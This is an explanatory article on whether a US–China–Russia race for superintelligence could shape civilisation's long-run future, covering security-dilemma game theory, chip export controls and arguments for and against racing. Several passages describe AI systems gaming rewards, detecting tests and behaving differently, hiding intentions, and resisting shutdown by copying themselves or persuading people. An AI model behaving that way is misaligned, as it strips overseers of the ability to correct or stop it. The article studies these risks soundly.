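# Whether an AI race between China, Russia and the United States could shape the long-run trajectory of civilisation

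## What an AI race is and how it could affect the far future

An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up its work on artificial intelligence (AI) because it fears that a rival will get ahead. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, which lead in the technology. Russia is far behind, though its president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. States have competed over new technology many times, and most of those contests mattered for a few decades. Some researchers and officials think this one could matter for far longer, because it could determine who or what governs human affairs for centuries, or lead to human extinction.

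### The technology

Developers train a modern AI system by feeding a very large body of text, images or other data through a program that adjusts its own internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers improve. The result is a model, and the most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Training and running a model require chips and processing power, known as compute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a decade in which developers used ever more data and compute to steadily improve performance. Competing over AI therefore largely means competing for chips and data centres.

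Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A few people say it already exists, and many more expect it within ten years. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, perhaps by as much as humans exceed mice.

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI systems already help engineers write the code for new AI systems. If better systems give better help, each generation could speed up the development of the next, both in software and in the design and manufacture of chips. Such rapid, self-reinforcing progress is called an intelligence explosion, and whether one will happen is an open question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times faster in the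 five years after AI overtook people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the problem of building AI whose goals are the ones its makers intend. Suppose a video company wants its viewers to be content. It cannot measure contentment, so it trains its recommendation system to maximise minutes watched as a stand-in. The system learns to recommend whatever keeps people watching, even when that means videos that keep them up until three in the morning and that they regret the next day.

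Developers of frontier models face the same gap. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward a system for behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often get the reward in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues point out that even when the behaviour is good, the reason for it remains largely unknown, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. Testing does not fully rule this out, because frontier systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

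Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend and nobody can any longer stop or correct them. The systems need not be malicious or conscious. Stephen Hawking compared the position humanity could end up in to that of ants whose anthill is flooded for a hydroelectric project by engineers who have nothing against ants. Switching the system off might be difficult, because a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent it, and could copy itself across the internet or persuade people not to do it.

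Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a survey of the field, treats the control of AI as related to the familiar problem of keeping armies, corporations and political parties answerable to the people they serve. Societies have always struggled with that problem and have sometimes failed, as military coups show. Dafoe expects the two problems to become entangled as AI strengthens some of those organisations.

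### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, two or more states build up weapons in response to one another. Aggression can drive the process, but it is not required. Suppose two states are both content to leave things as they are, but no authority above them can enforce a promise. One worries about an attack that may never come, so it builds warships. Its neighbour can count the ships but cannot be sure what they are for, so it plans for the bad case and builds its own. The first state takes the stronger fleet it now faces as proof that it was right to worry, and builds more ships. Both have spent heavily and neither is safer. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this situation the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

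In private life, people can usually make themselves safer without threatening others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an influential article on international relations, gave the example of putting bars on the windows of a house. Britain before the First World War had no such option. It needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy able to do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

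Jervis set out the logic with two games. In the stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts will eat well, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by exploiting the other's restraint. Applied to two states deciding whether to race, the games give these rankings, where 1 is the outcome a state likes best:

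| Outcome for a state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 4 | 4 |

In a stag hunt, each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and will hold back if assured that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather race while its rival holds back, so assurance is not enough. Racing is the only rational move if the game is played once, but cooperation becomes possible if it is repeated. Which game a race for superintelligence resembles depends heavily on whether leaders believe a superintelligence could be controlled. A government has no reason to want one first if it thinks nobody could control it, but a very strong reason if it thinks the winner could command it safely.

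In both games, the worst outcome is to hold back while the rival goes ahead, and Jervis thought fear of this outcome was the main driver of the dilemma. Americans who wanted a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, or "super", made the same argument, saying, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead.

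Assurance is also hard to get, because even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. And officials do not always notice that restraint is an option. For example, Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain alone, Russia alone or both built a line, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

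Scholars disagree about how strongly the security dilemma pushes states to compete. Jervis held that cooperation becomes easier when defence has the advantage over attack, or when a state could survive a rival's cheating. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, maintains that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. On Jervis's account, the prospects for restraint in AI depend on how badly a lead could hurt the state that lacks it, which is partly a question about the technology. Rosato's account gives much less reason to expect restraint, whatever the technology can do.

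### Why AI is not like a stock of warheads

A state can photograph its rival's shipyards and estimate the number of its missiles, but its rival's AI capability is harder to measure because AI is a general-purpose technology. Dafoe defines this as a technology that provides a valuable input to many processes and makes important further inventions possible. Steam engines and electricity are earlier examples. In 2022, Dafoe thought the word "arms" in "AI arms race" was mostly irrelevant, since governments were competing far more over supply chains, infrastructure, scientific capability and prestige than over weapons.

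This changes the race in several ways, some of which Dafoe takes from earlier work with Waqar Zaidi on the control of nuclear weapons. Dangerous uses of AI are difficult to separate from beneficial ones, so a ban on the dangerous uses tends to block beneficial ones too. A state that gave up advanced AI would also give up economic growth and scientific progress, which is not true of giving up a warhead. The skills and equipment needed for AI are more widespread than those for nuclear weapons ever were. Inspectors also have no obvious equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to visit. The closest is computer hardware, which has both civilian and military uses.

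It is also hard to know who is ahead in an AI race. Rendall and colleagues stress that measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about the balance of power between them, and either conclusion may be reason enough to speed up.

It is also unclear how much AI capability would be enough for a state. A nuclear power that can retaliate after any attack gains little from its 300th warhead, and decades of further invention did little to change this. Dafoe suspects that AI may have no comparable stopping point, because each improvement could still bring a useful advantage and so give states a reason to continue.

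### Terrible events and irreversible ones

The long-run trajectory of civilisation is its course over centuries or longer, including whether it survives and who or what governs it. An event can be terrible without permanently changing that course. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet West Germany and Japan were prosperous and peaceful within a generation.

An irreversible change, on the other hand, need not look terrible when it happens. If a government gained, without violence, the means to detect and stop every future attempt to replace it, every later generation would live under its rule. Lock-in is when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. How it could work and whether it could last are disputed. Human extinction is the clearest case of an event that is both terrible and irreversible.

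Given this distinction, anyone who claims that rivalry over AI could affect the far future has to show that it could cause a disaster and also give some reason to think that people could not recover.

### Four routes from a race to a lasting outcome

Writers on AI risk divide the dangers differently. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list failure to control powerful AI, misuse by malicious rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. Dafoe does not list rogue actors separately but adds the slow erosion of values through competition. Rendall and colleagues focus on the dangers of the race itself, which they identify as defeat by a rival, war and loss of control. Leaving aside rogue actors, who can do harm whether or not states are racing, these lists give four ways a race might set the long-run course of civilisation.

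One state may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. In the usual scenario, an intelligence explosion in one country turns a modest lead into an enormous one, and that country uses its AI to disarm or intimidate the others before they catch up. It would then rule the world, which no state has done before. AI could also help it stay in power. Dafoe mentions that ubiquitous surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian government more durable. The dominant state might not start as an autocracy, but Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

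Control may instead pass to AI systems. A race could make this more likely, mainly by hurrying development. Developers who expect to lose by waiting have less time and money to spend on alignment research. Rivalry also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to debate the risks. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one can decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. This loss of control would last if the systems were capable enough to resist every attempt to correct them.

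A great-power war could destroy or cripple civilisation. Automated forces might escalate faster than human commanders could intervene, which Dafoe, following the defence analyst Paul Scharre, calls a flash war. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack while it still could. The belief that superintelligence is near might be enough to prompt such an attack, even if superintelligence does not yet exist. The test of irreversibility is especially hard to apply to war, because a war could be the worst event in history and still leave survivors who rebuild.

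The remaining route is gradual, with no winner and no single disaster. Competitors face pressure to give up things people value whenever those things reduce their performance. Safety is one example, and Dafoe names privacy and equality as others. If armies, firms and ministries that leave decisions to AI outperform those that wait for human judgement, each would hand over a little more to keep up, and none could stop alone without falling behind. Eventually people might have very little say in how the world runs, even though nobody seized control from them. Dafoe worries that in the long run the future will be shaped by whatever competes best, which need not be good for humanity or for anything else.

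One of these routes can lead to another. A state that hurries toward dominance may lose control of what it builds, and its rivals' fear of that dominance may lead to war. Lasting change could also be for the better. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AGI might relieve scarcity, help states monitor arms agreements and make their promises to one another binding.

Views of the race fall roughly into three camps. Some hold that whoever builds superintelligence first could settle the world's future, so the United States and its allies must get there before China. Others hold that the competition is the gravest danger, because it could end in war or in AI that nobody controls, whichever country is ahead. Still others see several overlapping contests over chips, industry, military power and influence rather than a single race with a finish line, and think no country wins them permanently.

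## The case for winning the race

People who want the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first mostly accept that it would be dangerous. They think it would be far more dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian rival, and many add that a country with a comfortable lead can afford to be careful. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AGI is near, and superintelligence could follow it quickly.
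2. Whoever gets there first will have decisive military and economic power over everyone else.
3. A rival, above all China, will build it whatever the United States does.
4. The rival's rule would be worse than American leadership, and AI could make that rule permanent.
5. Therefore the United States and its allies must be first.

The conclusion depends on all of the premises. If AGI were fifty years away, there would be no hurry. If a lead brought only larger export earnings, a country could recover from losing it. If China had no interest in superintelligence, the United States could take as long as it liked. And a Chinese-led order that collapsed after forty years, as the Soviet one in Eastern Europe did, would be a disaster but would not determine civilisation's long-run trajectory.

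### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, the series describes an intelligence explosion that produces vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI. Those systems would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and Aschenbrenner thought they could fit a century of military invention into less than a decade.

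Aschenbrenner's example was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology such as guided munitions, stealth and sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. The war is good evidence of what a gap of decades can do, but it provides no evidence that AI could open such a gap in two years. He inferred that from his forecast of how fast automated research would go.

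In 2024 he thought Chinese models were at best equal to those of second-tier American developers. But he expected China to compete once its leaders understood what AGI meant, by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. If it stole the parameters of a finished AGI, it would not need to train its own. He feared that a dictatorship with AGI would be permanent, because past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup, while a robotic force could be perfectly obedient.

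Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in AI. According to a reading guide from Aalborg University, he later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted the goal of reaching AGI first. The top recommendation of the 32 in its annual report, according to the news site MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It also described the US and China as "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but that judgement covered a range of emerging technologies and is weak evidence about whether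 China was trying to build AGI.

The Commission can only advise, but President Donald Trump also describes AI as a contest with a winner. He rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the case most persistently. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article. Later that month Amodei explained the reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get enough chips to build it too, there would be two AI powers, and China might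 pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Denying China those chips would leave the United States and its allies leading alone, at least for a time, and an intelligence explosion might then make that lead last.

Amodei has kept to this position, though his dates have slipped a little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that such systems were likely if progress continued for another year or two. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. He now wants developers to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

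### How a lead could buy safety

The argument so far is about who rules, but the more persuasive version is about time. Even someone who distrusts every government can find that version plausible.

Suppose that, during an intelligence explosion, engineers discover that their newest system hides its intentions during tests, and they need six months to fix the problem. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. If its leaders believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate all the others, they would be under great pressure to continue without fixing the problem.

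Aschenbrenner contrasted leads of these same lengths. He wanted the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its advantage, either by waiting or by moving much of its compute from making systems more capable to making them safe. He had little faith in a treaty as an alternative, because he thought governments that took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also see what they stood to lose by coming second. Each would suspect the other of preparing to break out of the agreement.

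*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, argues that in a close race companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also doubts that a Chinese developer in the lead would be as careful as an American one. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern publication and misuse, and are weaker evidence about whether a Chinese developer would lose control of a superintelligence, since American developers have not solved that problem either.

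It is also uncertain how much of a lead safety measures would use up. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that they would set the United States back too little to affect the outcome. If that is right, a modest lead would be enough for such precautions, though perhaps not for a six-month halt.

The largest gap in the argument is that companies, not countries, train frontier models. An American company might be a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only two weeks ahead of another American one, which would leave it almost no time to be careful. Amodei recognises this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and proposes that democracies handle competition among their own companies through shared laws and industry standards. Without such rules, a national lead gives a country time to be careful, but its companies have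 little reason to use it.

### Why chip controls count as a safety measure

A country can lengthen its lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up is a poor way to gain time for safety, because the dangerous systems also arrive sooner. Slowing the rival avoids this problem. Supporters of export controls on chips therefore see them as a safety measure as well as a way to hold back a competitor. Amodei says the controls would give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

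Chips are the obvious target because developers need so many of them and because American and allied companies make the best ones. Amodei observes that spending more on training improves models fairly predictably. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods make each level cheaper to reach, but smarter models are so valuable that developers spend the savings on training them and keep buying chips.

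He was answering people who thought DeepSeek had made the controls pointless by coming close to American performance at a much lower cost. In his view, DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in prices, and the company reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips. AI that surpassed almost all humans would take millions of chips, he argued, and smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of trade but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion.

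There is some evidence from China that the controls hurt. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes DeepSeek's founder as complaining that his problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Tarun Chhabra, testifying for Anthropic before the Senate in December 2025, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up (Chhabra, 2025).

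Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and find better methods. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its major chip programmes years before the controls, and that finding better methods takes a lot of compute because researchers have to run experiments. Amodei concedes that the controls can delay China by no more than a few years, after which it will make its own chips, but he thinks the critical period will fall within those years. If powerful AI takes much longer to arrive, the advantage from the controls may be gone by then.

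So far, the controls have worked less well than the theory suggests. The first ones date from 2022, yet in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, which is nearer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. Anthropic attributes the small lead to smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It thinks closing these loopholes could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Chinese developers are its competitors.

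### The same argument seen from Beijing and Moscow

A reader in Beijing could accept most of the premises and draw the opposite conclusion. American companies are trying to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wrote that those who have it will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Amodei wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, and wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade" those autocracies from within. A Chinese official who takes these statements at face value has good reason to fear an American victory.

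Chinese responses treat American talk of safety as a cover for holding China back. When Amodei asked Washington, in his September 2026 essay on pacing AI, to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). In a passage that Alberto quotes, the state-run newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and to shut China out of the governance of AI.

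The parallel is only partial, because the ministry and the newspaper objected to American dominance and neither said that China must dominate instead. But a government that expects its rival to use a lead against it has a reason to catch up, even if it has no wish to rule the world.

Russia's position is different because it has little prospect of leading. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. This matches the American premise about decisive power, but for Russia it is mainly a reason to fear whichever country is ahead.

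### Would the winner use its power well?

Aschenbrenner favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and democracies let people experiment, disagree and correct their mistakes. An authoritarian victor could end all of that. Aschenbrenner says he does not rely on Americans having better values, but his argument does appear to assume that the United States would behave well with more power than any state has ever had. He admits that any holder of superintelligence would face a "terrible temptation" to crush dissent, and places his hopes in the constitutional tradition of the United States.

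*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a future under the Chinese Communist Party might be decent for most people and still lose most of its potential value, because moral progress would stop. That loss could be enormous if civilisation eventually spread across the universe. The case for winning the race therefore only requires American leadership to be better than the alternative, even if it is not good.

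Amodei also takes seriously the danger that AI could be abused within democracies. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he fears, and he also includes AI companies, among them his own. He compares a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he worries about a drone army that a handful of people could command without anyone else's cooperation. In his June 2026 essay, he suggested giving courts or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons and banning the domestic use of fully autonomous ones.

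These proposals are sensible, but they may not take effect in time. Amodei himself observes that Congress can take several years to act, and he expects powerful AI in one or two. If the winner's power could become permanent, the safeguards that matter are those in force when it wins. He also acknowledges that such safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

### Does acting on the argument make the rival race?

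If Washington announces that it must win, Beijing may decide that it has to compete, which is the security dilemma again. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses him of helping to create the situation he claims to describe, because treating superintelligence as a matter of national security encourages governments to respond with military force and deterrence when they might otherwise have treated it as a shared danger.

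The objection is strongest if China is not yet racing. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, a Brookings Institution analysis, argues that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and mainly want to use AI throughout industry, health care, science and government. Aschenbrenner partly conceded the point in 2024, when he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership recognised the importance of AGI.

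He replies that China will realise how important AI is anyway. As AI companies' revenues and valuations soar and machines begin to do the work of software engineers, governments will see what is happening without reading an American essay. Anthropic adds that Beijing has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to overtake the United States. Amodei similarly argues that China is determined to build its own chips whether or not America sells it any.

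These replies show that China wants to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers, but not that it would hurry toward superintelligence if the United States held back. A crash programme in Washington could well persuade China to hurry. The objection applies less to chip controls, because they limit what China can build whatever it intends, though they may still strengthen its desire to build advanced AI.

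## The case against racing at all

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the country that did it. They do not dispute that superintelligence is near or that it would settle who rules, as other critics might. They grant that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They also assume that states care most about their own survival, because people who want to race usually present it as self-defence rather than conquest.

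An American lead in AI over China or Russia would be decisive only under demanding conditions. The military value of AI would have to rise suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The lead would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a rival that could still destroy American cities could resist American demands. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same conditions make a race likely to end badly.

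### How the premises count against the race

If the United States starts a crash programme that China and Russia believe will end their ability to retaliate, they may prefer to attack American data centres and chip factories while they still can. They might hope to keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The first is that the rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and nobody needs to beat them. The second is to race in secret, but a project on this scale would be hard to hide. Rivals can monitor construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The third is that the rivals think they have a good chance of winning. That requires a race so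 close that nobody has the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety. A close race with China would also not reassure Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and little prospect of coming first.

Better security does not solve the problem. If foreign spies can steal the model, rivals will easily keep up, but preventing the theft gives those rivals more reason to use force.

As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The paper studies war games about an AI race, in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence of what a government would do, because players don't suffer the consequences of a real war.

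The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give one country a decisive advantage. An AI that could overpower the Chinese armed forces could overpower the American ones too. A country could pull that far ahead only if its systems were improving extremely fast. The methods that controlled one system might then fail on the next, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones, especially in a race.

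Even if a country avoided war and kept control of its AI, whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. A coup would become much easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would likewise need principles that outranked its operators' instructions. Choosing those principles takes time and public debate, and a secret crash programme allows neither. The American constitutional tradition works by stopping anyone from holding this much power, which weakens the case for relying on it, as Aschenbrenner hoped to.

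A country can benefit from coming first only if it survives all three of these dangers. Nobody knows the real odds, but if it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have only about an even chance of surviving them all.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Many supporters of racing would accept much of this but answer that there is no choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one of them: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." On this view, each country does best by racing whatever its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the view with the following scores for the United States and China, where the American score comes first and higher is better.

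| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case. China faces the same payoffs, so it races too, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

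Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. They give it these scores:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States should still race if China does. But if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of only 2 from racing, compared with 10 from holding back too, because a country racing alone still risks war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

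The scores also determine how much the United States would need to trust China before holding back. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. On these scores, American leaders could think that China would probably cheat and still be right to hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections need not be perfect.

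The result depends on scores chosen for illustration. The table makes being left behind only slightly worse than a race between the two countries. If being left behind scored −10 instead of 0, American leaders would need to be about 58% sure of China's restraint. Someone who fears permanent Chinese rule might score it much lower still.

Katzke and Futerman allow for leaders who put their country before humanity. In one of their examples, American leaders are about to build a superintelligence and believe they have a 90% chance of controlling it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. They consider domination as bad as loss of control, so they go ahead, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. But an agreement that reduced the 20% risk to below 10% would make restraint the safer choice, even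 for leaders who cared only about their own country.

Two papers from the American research organisation RAND model the race differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, the more pessimistic approach. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. A model's conclusions about cooperation therefore depend heavily on which dangers it includes.

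### What racing adds to the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race more narrowly than most politicians do. They consider a country to be racing if the main purpose of its frontier AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. A country can try to do well in AI for ordinary economic reasons without racing.

They list five ways that advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: a takeover by misaligned AI, a seizure of power by people who control obedient AI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, a gradual handover of decisions to machines, and a collapse after repeated disruptions. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the first, since an AI that obeys its owner could still help that owner seize power. Preventing the others requires laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which faster chips do little to speed up.

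Supporters of racing make a serious argument that slowing AI down would not reduce the takeover risk, because it would also slow safety research. Safety researchers learn most from the newest systems, which may soon do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, a stronger system replaces each generation of AI in half the time. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation and use it in their work, so they will have learned less by the time any given level of capability arrives. Many safety researchers also spend their time testing systems for dangerous behaviour, and a failed test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

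The prize may also be smaller than supporters of racing think. A country slightly behind the leader might still be able to defend itself, and it might steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add these considerations to the prisoner's dilemma one at a time:

| Outcome for a state | The racers' view | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
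|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers that only the order of the numbers matters. Judged by that order, the danger of a two-sided race is not enough to change the game. In the second column, racing is still each country's best move, even though both would regret the result. The game changes only when a government prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. A government that valued supremacy highly enough could accept everything they say about a two-sided race and still join it. They could have strengthened their case by lowering the score for racing alone, which they leave at 4 when they add the risks, because a country racing alone could also lose control of what it built.

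Their doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage strengthen the case "The Manhattan Trap" makes against racing, because that case no longer depends on the advantage being decisive. If it is decisive, trying to get superintelligence first may provoke a war or end in loss of control. If it is not, a country can survive coming second and loses its main reason to hurry. An advantage too small to dominate a rival might still be well worth having, but a country can pursue it through ordinary competition in technology, which neither paper opposes.

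### The triple risk

In an October 2026 paper, the same two authors and Matthew Rendall group the dangers of a race to superintelligence into three: being overtaken by the rival, triggering a war and losing control of AI. States in earlier arms races faced the first two, but the third is new.

At most one country can win an AI race, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States. People in a leading country can easily forget that it could be overtaken, and this becomes more likely if American talk of a race draws China into one.

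Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over work that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to attack, but they are also less likely to take precautions against losing control of their own systems.

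Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two risks, because it could end in human extinction. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival. Some people reasoned similarly about nuclear war during the Cold War, using the slogan "better dead than Red". If several governments took such a gamble, humanity would face the combined risk.

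Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead could give the United States time to work on safety. His plan works only if the United States reaches superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidates Beijing into accepting American safety rules or disarms it without intolerable losses. Washington must also still want those rules and be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

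### What if the rival races anyway?

If the United States stopped and China continued, the first superintelligence might come from a less careful developer. Stopping would not protect Americans from an AI that nobody could control, and it would give them less influence over how China built it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

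Some opponents of racing acknowledge that a pause by one country may not stop the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Dung is one of the authors, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Yet in one of the paper's scenarios, the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and although this is its best choice, the country behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.

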